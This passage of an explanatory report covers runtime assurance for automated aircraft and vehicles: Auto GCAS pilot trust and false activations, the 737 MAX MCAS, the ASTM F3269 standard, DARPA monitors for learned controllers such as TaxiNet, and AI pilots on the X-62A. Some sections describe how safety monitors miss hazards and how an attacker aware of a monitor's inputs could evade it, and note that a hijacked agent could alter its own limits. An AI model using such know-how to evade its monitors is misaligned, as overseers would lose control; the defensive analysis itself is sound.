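The 1.5-second limit came from flight tests. Test pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had started the recovery sooner or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between reaching that threshold and the last moment at which the aircraft's strongest recovery would clear the ground.

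The tests also showed that pilots wanted an aggressive recovery that used much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver. A gentle climb would have to begin earlier, while the pilot still saw no danger. Niedober and colleagues argue that the same time limit applies to all aircraft, because the strength of the recovery already reflects what each aircraft can do.

Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which has the same weakness as a fixed altitude trigger. The table is for a jet that flies at 800 feet per second with wings level and recovers with a 5 g pull-up.

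| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds before it | Height at which the nuisance budget begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 20 ft | 105 ft | 125 ft |
| 30° | 650 ft | 600 ft | 1,250 ft |
| 60° | 2,340 ft | 1,040 ft | 3,380 ft |

A limit of 1,250 feet would suit the 30-degree dive, but in the 5-degree dive the system would take control about 16 seconds before the budget begins. A time limit adjusts to all three dives.

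Sources disagree about when Auto GCAS acts. Koltai, Ho and colleagues put the trigger at 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, while Burns told Air Force Magazine it was 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. Burns's figure seems more likely because it leaves 1.5 seconds as the most that pilots accept. Niedober and colleagues likewise describe the 1.5 seconds as an allowance that must cover errors in the map, sensors and predicted recovery.

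### What pilots thought of it

Auto GCAS "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation for air-safety investigators. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots to find out what changed pilots' minds. The pilots' most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, its familiar roll and pull-up, and the chevrons that showed when it was about to act.

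Koltai and colleagues give a fuller account of what appear to be the same interviews. All 15 pilots had flown with Auto GCAS, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. Eleven graphed their trust in the system against its capability. They generally began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the level its performance justified. Most were comfortable with a system that did the whole job and told them afterward.

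These pilots had helped develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more positive about it. Even so, some said that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. The interviewers also heard that some decision makers still believed good pilots do not crash. Rumors also hurt the system's reputation, including one that blamed it for failing in a crash, although the aircraft did not have it.

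Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service, asking how useful and easy to use they found it and how they used it. Pilots who considered it useful reported using it more. Ease of use was more weakly correlated with how useful they thought it was. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, which may not match what pilots do. In St. Onge's Army study, aviators' trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, even though using it more improved their performance.

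*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with operational F-16 pilots during the first year of the study. The pilots generally accepted Auto-GCAS and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They tended to attribute its faults to hardware, and its saves increased their trust. Unexpectedly, pilots also said that an activation did not harm their reputation, which removes one possible reason for switching the system off.

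The same study found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. Among the 15 test pilots, three said that having Auto GCAS would affect their flying, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Pilots could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly, which would undermine the design because it assumes that pilots fly as they did before. Koltai and colleagues found that test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development usually wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on, so that a pilot could recover before the automation did.

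### A hundred false activations for each real one

Even a safety layer that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong most of the times it activates, because real emergencies are even rarer. Suppose a fleet has one real emergency per 100,000 flight hours, and its safety layer catches every one but activates falsely once per 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, 100 of its 101 activations are false.

A pilot who flies 2,000 hours in a career would experience about two false activations and have a 2 percent chance of a real emergency. Most pilots would therefore know the layer only as a nuisance. Switching it off can still be a bad choice, even for a pilot whose own experience fits that view. In a fleet of 600 jets that each fly 200 hours a year, the layer would prevent about 1.2 crashes a year and cause about 120 false activations.

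The layer already catches every emergency, so better detection would not improve the ratio of false to real activations. Cutting false activations to one in 10,000 hours would still leave ten for each real one. Engineers can reduce false activations by making the layer act later, but this leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

The figures for Auto GCAS are uncertain. About 12 percent of the 142 pilots surveyed, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list only four confirmed saves, so most of those pilots had probably experienced something else. Some of the other activations may have been deliberate demonstrations or recoveries from danger that weren't counted as saves, so they were not necessarily false.

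Organizations switch off troublesome warnings too. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The island's air traffic control had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled it over most of the area because of nuisance alarms. US accident investigators listed this as a contributing cause. They calculated that the system would otherwise have alerted controllers roughly a minute before the crash.

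Drivers seem to judge each system separately. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked cars at dealerships in the Washington area and found front crash prevention turned on in more than 90 percent of the cars that had it, but lane-departure systems turned on in only about half. Front crash prevention normally stays silent until a collision is close, while a lane warning can sound whenever a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signaling.

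### When the safety layer itself is the danger

Unlike a false warning, which is only an annoyance, a false intervention can cause an accident. If a car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, the car behind may hit it. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking with driver-assistance features in use. The same month, it began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas over 278 complaints that their automatic emergency braking had activated for no reason. Six of those complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries.

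This comes to one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,200 Hondas. These figures do not measure the rate of false braking, because many drivers never complain and a complaint does not prove a fault. They also do not count the collisions that braking prevented. When NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars, it estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

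The rule also requires tests for false activations. A car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without adding more than 0.25 g of braking. These tests cover two known causes of false braking, but a car could pass both and still brake for a shadow or an overhead sign.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a protective function kept acting on a false reading. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured this angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used electric trim to bring it back up, and after a five-second pause MCAS pushed it down again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before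 the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

Pilots could not easily overrule MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer from pushing the nose down, but pulling back did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they did not know existed.

Two switches on the Boeing 737 MAX could cut power to the stabilizer motor and so stop MCAS from pushing the nose down. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used them. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer any further, but it was already so far out of position, and the aircraft so fast, that the crew could not move it back by hand. They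 restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. It also limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The first change makes a false activation less likely, and the other two limit the damage if one occurs.

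### Should a combat pilot have an off switch?

The strongest argument for an off switch is that the pilot may have information that the safety layer lacks. A pilot may be flying low on purpose to avoid enemy radar, and an automatic pull-up could expose the jet. If the map is wrong or the aircraft is damaged, an automatic recovery may be dangerous. An enemy might also try to trigger recoveries. An off switch can also be valuable when a faulty system keeps intervening, as the Lion Air crew that landed safely showed.

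But pilots are least able to decide whether Auto GCAS should be on when they most need it. An unconscious pilot cannot switch it back on, and a disoriented one may not realize anything is wrong. The fighter pilots who thought only their colleagues needed the system might also be too ready to switch it off. Its first save came during a steep strafing attack, the kind of flying in which a pilot might want no interference.

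Pilots can also flip the wrong switch. Air Combat Command describes an F-16 pilot who was intercepting a light aircraft at low speed and altitude. The pilot meant to retract the flaps but instead selected the jet's backup flight-control mode, whose switch has the same shape as the flap switch and is right beside it. The jet shuddered, as it normally does in that situation, but the pilot mistook this for a malfunction and ejected. The investigation found that the ejection caused the loss of the aircraft.

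Much of the dispute disappears if pilots can cancel a single recovery without disabling the whole system. Auto GCAS lets a pilot who is awake and sees that a pull-up is wrong stop it. The pilot can do so only after the pull-up starts, because the system triggers less than a second before the last safe moment and has no time to ask permission. Canceling therefore can't prevent the first movement, which may be enough to reveal a hidden jet. It also works poorly against a fault that keeps causing recoveries, as the Lion Air captain's repeated corrections showed. These limits are a case for keeping an off switch, preferably one that is hard to move by accident and that turns the system back on for the next flight.

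NHTSA's rule for cars takes a similar approach. It bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking, but makes an exception for police cars, whose drivers may need to get close to another vehicle or push it off the road. A combat pilot has an even stronger case for such an exception, but is also more likely than a police driver to lose consciousness.

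Lyons and colleagues confirm that F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off during operations, but they do not report how often this happens. The number of saves does not show it either, because that count includes only jets with the system switched on.

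## What does the ASTM F3269 standard require?

The U.S. Air Force approves its own aircraft, so it could accept Auto GCAS based on flight tests. A civil manufacturer has to convince an outside authority, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). ASTM International, a standards organization, wrote F3269 to help manufacturers do this with runtime assurance.

F3269 is a *consensus standard*. A committee that includes manufacturers, researchers and regulators drafts the text, and ASTM's members vote on it. The standard has no legal force by itself, but an authority can accept a standard as a *means of compliance*, which is one way to show that an aircraft meets a rule. The authority may also require changes. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), a list for small airplanes, includes a guide to electrical loads only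 on the condition that "must" replaces "should" throughout. A company can also propose its own method. In 2026 the FAA accepted ParaZero's method for drones that fly over people as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one.

### Two editions

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) covered only how a drone flies. ASTM expected authorities to accept it as a means of compliance. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is more than twice as long and covers aircraft systems generally, so a manufacturer could apply it to an engine controller or to software that combines sensor readings. ASTM still had drones in mind but suggests that the method may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. In this edition, ASTM no longer states that it expects authorities to accept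 the standard, only that it anticipates a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify.

The 2021 edition appears to be the latest. ASTM lists it as active, and a recent contents list from the Japanese Standards Association still includes it.

### Which parts need assurance

Traditional certification treats every component as contributing to safety, so each one needs evidence that its developers built it carefully. The *design assurance level* sets how much evidence is needed, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. For software, the evidence includes tests and records that trace the code to written requirements. A neural network has no such records because its behavior comes from training data.

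F3269 requires this evidence for every part except the primary controller, which ASTM calls the complex function.

| Part in F3269 | In the braking vehicle | Needs the required assurance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (primary controller) | Learned driving software | No |
| Input manager | Checks the distance and speed readings | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Predicts whether braking would still stop the vehicle in time | Yes |
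| Switch | Connects the driving software or the fallback to the brakes | Yes |
| Recovery function (fallback) | Brakes fully | Yes |

The level depends on how dangerous a failure of the primary controller would be. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues who worked on the standard's second edition, gives the example of a function that would need level A. Every part that guards against that function's failure then needs level A too, so the method saves work only if those parts are much simpler than the primary controller.

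The input manager performs two kinds of check. *Data conditioning* rejects or marks impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. *Dynamic consistency checking* compares independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. For the braking vehicle, the distance readings must shrink at the rate the speed sensor implies. The input manager also reports how accurate and how old each value is. The fallback may use only data that has come through the input manager.

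ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. Assurance work already done on that controller may still count. Nagarajan and colleagues take this point from a 2016 study of autopilots for small airplanes, which argued that an authority does not have to treat the controller as a complete black box.

### Boundaries, coverage and time

The 2021 edition has 32 numbered requirements. One is only a recommendation, because it says the fallback "should", rather than "shall", inform the monitor if it cannot provide an output. None of the 32 sets a maximum delay or failure rate. Applicants work out their own figures, write them into the specification for the larger system, such as the aircraft, and then verify that the design meets them.

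The designer first sets *predefined bounds*, which roughly correspond to the constraint set, and then a trigger threshold inside them, which marks the edge of the trigger set. Crossing the predefined bounds counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the primary controller caused the problem. If the fallback stops the vehicle short of the obstacle and has to hold it there because the driving software keeps commanding acceleration, ASTM counts that as safe operation.

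Next, the designer has to calculate the system's *coverage*:

coverage = (states that some fallback can keep safe) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect misbehavior).

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Suppose the vehicle's fallback can stop it on dry roads but not on ice, and its distance sensor works in clear air but not in fog. The system then covers only dry roads in clear air. The designer could add a radar for fog or a different fallback for ice. Otherwise, the vehicle must avoid those conditions, because ASTM requires designers to ensure the system operates only within its coverage. A design with several monitors also needs an arbitrator to choose between conflicting recommendations, and one with several fallbacks needs an order of priority. ASTM suggests choosing the fallback with the least risky outcome.

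The threshold must also leave enough time for the fallback to take over and complete the recovery. The 2017 edition divided the delay before recovery into the time to process sensor data, the time to reach a decision and the time for the fallback to begin acting. For the vehicle moving at 3.5 meters per second in the earlier example, delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds would add up to the half second that put the threshold at 9.875 meters. Another tenth of a second of sensor processing would move the threshold to about 10.7 meters. The 2021 edition requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and gives an example in an appendix.

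ASTM recommends measures against nuisance activations and chatter but does not require them. The designer should set the threshold to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate, but the applicant decides what that rate is.

### A cargo drone with a geofence

One example in the standard comes from the German Aerospace Center, which studied low-altitude cargo flights in a project called ALAADy. The aircraft flies over unpopulated land, and its monitor compares its position with a *geofence*, a virtual boundary. If the aircraft crosses it, the fallback ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

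The monitor needs a reliable position and a map but no information about how the autopilot works. The geofence has to lie well inside the edge of the unpopulated area, because ending a flight takes time. An aircraft flying at 50 meters per second that takes ten seconds to come down could travel another 500 meters. The 2017 edition called this kind of fallback *terminal*, because it never returns control. It may destroy the aircraft, which is acceptable only because nobody is aboard.

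Humans have different roles in other appendices. In an example contributed by Mike Vukas of the FAA, the primary controller is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, and the human pilot is a second fallback. In the ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function, although ASTM acknowledges that a pilot's license is some evidence of competence.

### What regulators have done with it

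Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted F3269 as a general means of compliance. FAA staff helped write the second edition, but that did not commit the agency to accepting it. The first table of the FAA's November 2026 list does not include F3269. The list is meant for traditional small airplanes, and the FAA says novel designs need separate evaluation.

An applicant can still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft. The FAA handles ASTM's standard for electric propulsion project by project in the same way. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) provides a shared vocabulary for early discussions with the authority.

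Runtime assurance could also be used in light-sport aircraft, since Nagarajan and colleagues expect it to help make aircraft simpler to fly. New US rules for these aircraft took effect in July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that the FAA accepted several consensus standards for them, but none that would let a manufacturer designate an aircraft as having simplified flight controls.

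The best opportunity for F3269 may be Part 108, a proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the rule would replace case-by-case certification with "airworthiness acceptance" based on consensus standards. The FAA would still have to accept F3269 for this purpose. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gave April 2, 2026, as the deadline for the final rule, but Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that it was still under federal review on December 3.

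In Europe, runtime assurance fits best in EASA's *specific category*, where the requirements for a drone depend on the risk of its mission. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can reduce that risk by enforcing limits on where, how high and how fast the drone flies. ALAADy's geofence is an example.

EASA is taking a different approach to learned components in certified aircraft. It belongs to a joint working group of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, which is writing the standard ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's two stages. Developers first design and validate the learned component, then implement it and verify it on the aircraft's hardware. This produces evidence about the component itself, whereas F3269 constrains a component that lacks such evidence. A manufacturer could use both approaches. *GURU* (2026)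 described ED-324/ARP6983 as still in development in November.

Researchers have used F3269 more readily than regulators have. Skoog, Hook and Ryan applied the first edition to a highly autonomous aircraft in 2020, and Collins Aerospace applied the standard in a taxiing demonstration for DARPA.

### Almost nothing about security

No requirement in F3269 mentions a deliberate attack. The word "security" appears only once in the numbered sections, which contain all the requirements, and that is in a list of keywords. ASTM covers attacks in a separate standard, F3532, on protecting aircraft systems from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The FAA accepts F3532 without changes for small airplanes. Part 108 as proposed would also require drone operators to have cybersecurity policies, according to DLA Piper.

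In F3269, *assured* means having enough evidence of rigor. A satellite navigation receiver could meet that definition and still report a false position if an attacker broadcast a counterfeit signal. The input manager would detect an impossible heading but, like a model-compliance monitor, could miss a constant error in the distance.

The second edition is also less strict about keeping the parts separate. In 2017, ASTM required manufacturers to partition the primary controller from the monitor, switch and fallback. Protection against a hijacked primary controller depends on this separation. In 2021, ASTM only recommended partitioning, and it left the integration of hardware and software outside the standard's scope. Other standards partly make up for this. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires programs that share a computer to meet the highest assurance level among them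 unless the developer shows that they are properly separated. F3269 does not require mathematically verified security software.

### A practical route, or a burden moved elsewhere?

F3269 gives manufacturers a way to use software that could not pass traditional certification. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the primary controller could be a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. They also expect that manufacturers could update the primary controller after approval with few changes to the certification. For a neural network that its developers keep retraining, these easier updates may be worth more than the savings on the first approval.

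The main objection to F3269 is that it replaces the need to verify the primary controller with the need to show that the monitor is complete. ASTM requires the monitor to detect behavior that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state, but it gives no method for showing that the designer has considered every such behavior. The coverage calculation can't show this either, because the designer chooses which quantities go into it. If the vehicle's designer includes distance and speed but forgets the grip of the road, the calculation treats ice and dry asphalt alike and shows no gap.

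The objection is more serious for some hazards than for others. A small program can check whether a drone has crossed a geofence, because the check depends only on the drone's position, and engineers can assure that program by ordinary methods. Checking that a landing site is free of people is much harder. The monitor would have to recognize people in camera images, which probably takes a neural network. F3269 would then require the same evidence for that network that the manufacturer could not produce for the primary controller.

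Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a more cautious limit. ALAADy's monitor does not have to recognize people, because the geofence keeps the aircraft away from where they live. This makes the monitor simple enough to assure, but the geofence rules out deliveries to towns.

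## What did DARPA's programs show about learned controllers?

In 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a program called Assured Autonomy to test ways of making learned components safe enough for vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the program's aim as assurance that continues while the vehicle operates. A learned component may encounter conditions missing from its training data, so evidence collected before deployment can go out of date.

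The first phase lasted 18 months and ended shortly before January 2020. Research teams tested their tools on a small aircraft from Boeing, a military off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle.

### A network that had only seen mornings

Boeing's test problem was TaxiNet, a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centerline of a runway or taxiway. It uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is left or right of the line, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports conditions in a flight simulator under which an aircraft using TaxiNet strayed far from the centerline or left the runway.

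Collins Aerospace built an architecture around the network based on the 2017 edition of F3269. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that calculate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. The third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors, and the system uses it only when the other two are unavailable. Its errors grow quickly. An acceleration reading that is wrong by 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by half a meter after ten seconds and 18 meters after a minute.

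One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and another sets the aircraft's speed to normal, slow or halt. Collins generated both from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens any stop that follows. The braking vehicle from the earlier sections needs 6.125 meters to stop from 3.5 meters per second, but about 1.5 meters from half that speed. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, to help the aircraft return to normal speed after an intervention.

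To create a defect, Collins trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft when its predicted distance from the centerline grew too large.

TaxiNet was a favorable case for runtime assurance because an aircraft on the ground can simply stop, and the monitors could measure the same distance as the network by simpler means. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. Even for TaxiNet, GPS that is accurate enough to check the network is probably accurate enough to steer by, so the network is most useful when GPS fails and the best monitor is unavailable.

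### The monitor that missed the skid marks

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used software to learn the monitor from simulated failures. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran TaxiNet 500 times in a flight simulator, varying the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 meters of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there. From these runs, the software built the monitor as a decision tree that predicted when TaxiNet would fail.

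The first monitor used only conditions that stay fixed during a run. It raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centerline. Torfah and colleagues then gave the monitor information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. The second monitor learned to hand over control on the marks and return it once the aircraft had passed them.

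This example shows the weakness of F3269's coverage calculation. The first monitor could not detect a cause of failure that its designers had left out of its inputs, and they noticed the gap only because the simulated aircraft kept running off the runway. The fallback was also unproven, since it was a simple stand-in for a human driver. A real aircraft would need a reliable way to detect skid marks, which the simulator supplied as data.

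Torfah and colleagues tuned the learning toward false alarms, so the monitor missed fewer dangerous situations. They do not recommend a monitor that never misses one, because it would raise so many alarms that people would ignore it.

The monitor's limits matter just as much. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) tested a similar centerline network from a range of starting positions and headings. Almost no run stayed within 30 feet of the centerline throughout, so a monitor with that limit would have interrupted nearly every run. About half stayed within 40 feet.

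Waiting before raising an alarm avoids reacting to brief errors but lets the aircraft move farther off course. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees away from the runway's direction and has not corrected this after about ten seconds. At 5 meters per second, the aircraft could move almost 9 meters sideways in that time, enough to leave a narrow taxiway.

### Results in the air, on land and under water

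Boeing used a simulator and a small test aircraft for the evaluation at the end of the first phase. According to DARPA, the software on the real aircraft detected an obstacle and found a route around it. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera images, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. DARPA's account shows that the monitors worked in these exercises, but not how reliable they were, because it gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays.

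On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. A learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles, and the vehicle had to follow a planned path around the obstacles. HRL combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from the mathematical model, much like the model-compliance monitors described earlier. DARPA reports a significant improvement over a baseline system but again gives no figures.

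Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle had to inspect a seafloor structure without a map. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania supplied the learning and assurance tools. The vehicle needed much less time and energy than before, and it completed in one mission what would normally have taken several. However, these performance gains show little about how well the monitor detected failures.

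In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt describe tests of the monitors themselves. In one simulation, a car traveling at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour had to stop 1 to 3 meters short of another car about 100 meters ahead. A network estimated the distance from camera images. Its 8,160 training images included only light rain, and an anomaly detector had to recognize when heavier rain made the images unfamiliar. The paper reports few false alarms and a short detection delay. The delay has to be short because at 100 kilometers per hour the car covers 1.4 meters between images.

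### An enemy who knows the monitor

By its later stages, the program had produced design and testing tools, several monitored demonstration vehicles and methods for combining proofs with runtime evidence. Its second phase also flew learned components. Collins worked on a network that proposes maneuvers to avoid other aircraft, with a conventional avoidance program as the fallback. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper on a flight test of such a network, which Collins and Boeing researchers presented in September 2022.

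The program does not seem to have tested the monitor against an enemy who knows how it works. Karsai and colleagues simulated an attack on camera images, but it appears to have targeted the network rather than the monitor. DARPA's goals for the second phase were better coverage of hazards, robustness to changes in the environment, larger systems and better responses to emergencies, with no mention of a deliberate attacker. The collision-avoidance work assumed that other aircraft would behave in certain ways, an assumption that an enemy pilot would have reason to violate.

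For the morning-only network, the problem was afternoon light, which does not change in response to the monitor, so a monitor that catches it once will probably catch it again. But an attacker who knew that Berkeley's first monitor considered only the weather, the time and the starting position could paint over the centerline on a cloudy morning, and nothing the monitor considered would trigger an alarm.

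### AI pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program put learned controllers in a fighter jet. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded their AI agents into the X-62A (VISTA), a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. The agents flew 21 test flights, and in September 2023 they began practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

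The main protection was a set of *safety trips* from the 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the software disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, a test pilot who flew as a safety pilot in the program, called the experience "disconcerting" because the situation still seems to be getting worse for a moment.

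This is a Simplex system with a person as the final fallback. In the X-62A, a human takes over from unverified software, which reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, where software takes over from the pilot as the unverified controller. The limits are well within what an F-16 can do, so the safety pilot has room to recover.

Because the safety trips do not depend on how the agent works, developers could change an agent and fly it again within hours, according to an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. Simplex had served the same purpose as the safety trips in factories in 1995.

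TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the safety trips as part of the agents, but The Air Current places them in the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) also places them in the aircraft and calls them a second, switching layer of runtime assurance. The location matters because a faulty or hijacked agent might change the limits if they were inside it.

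Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a proposed test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. They considered the X-62A and a modified Learjet as the aircraft the network would fly. Their plan relied heavily on rules about where and when to fly. For example, a minimum altitude removed the danger of hitting the ground, so the team did not have to show that the network could avoid terrain.

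| Protection | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|
| More than 200 flight limits on the X-62A | Software in the aircraft |
| Structural limits and combat training rules that developers build into the agent | The agent, with no guarantee |
| Taking control for any other reason | The safety pilot |
| Flying the jet after a safety trip | The safety pilot |
| Daylight, clear weather, altitude limits and no nearby traffic in the Have Leash plan | Range rules and the people who apply them |

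The ACE program manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the safety pilots never had to take control from the AI (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). TWZ reports that the agents broke none of the training rules for mock combat. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but neither account gives the number of safety trips.

The safety pilot might not have been able to prevent every accident. When the two jets were closest, safety depended mainly on the software and the opponent's flying. The U.S. Air Force says that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from meeting. An alert pilot needs about two seconds after a ground-collision warning to begin a recovery reliably, so the safety pilot might not have had time to correct a late wrong turn by the agent.

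### A filter on the same jet

The safety trips end an experiment when they intervene. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler alternative on the X-62A. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a backup maneuver from the jet's current state to calculate the remaining margin, and blends more of that maneuver into the pilot's command as the margin shrinks. For the braking vehicle, an equal blend of full acceleration and full braking would hold its speed constant.

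Guardrails is based on control barrier functions, but it does not solve an optimization problem in each cycle. It needs only the simulated margin, while an ordinary filter would also need to know how that margin changes with every variable in the aircraft model, which takes a lot of computing.

In 14 tests over five flights, the filter kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes give 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one in five such tests would fail, by the same reasoning applied earlier to Auto GCAS. A human flew every test, although the filter could supervise an AI agent in the same way. The pilot acted as a hostile primary controller, which is the only kind of attack that a runtime assurance proof already covers.

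### From the X-62A to ordinary F-16s

Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's next program, told Aerospace America that the ACE agents received "perfect" information from simulations instead of live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, likewise notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries.

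In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A began using a live infrared sensor. In tests that ended in April, they used it to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agents also locked onto the target themselves, a task human operators had done in earlier tests.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program is moving such agents to ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit called VENOM. The jets first flew with the kit in June 2026, and an agent took control in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A human pilot took off, handed over control and took it back to land.

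DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and describes a switch that lets the pilot move between human and AI control. The pilot is the clearest protection in this account, which does not mention an equivalent of the X-62A's 200 safety trips. The F-16's own flight computer may still prevent some dangerous maneuvers, but DARPA does not specify which protections remain active when an agent is flying.

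The planned tests will be much harder. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents will move from dogfights to four-against-four combat beyond visual range, and will face electronic warfare and deception. DARPA acknowledges that many questions remain about the trustworthiness of combat AI.

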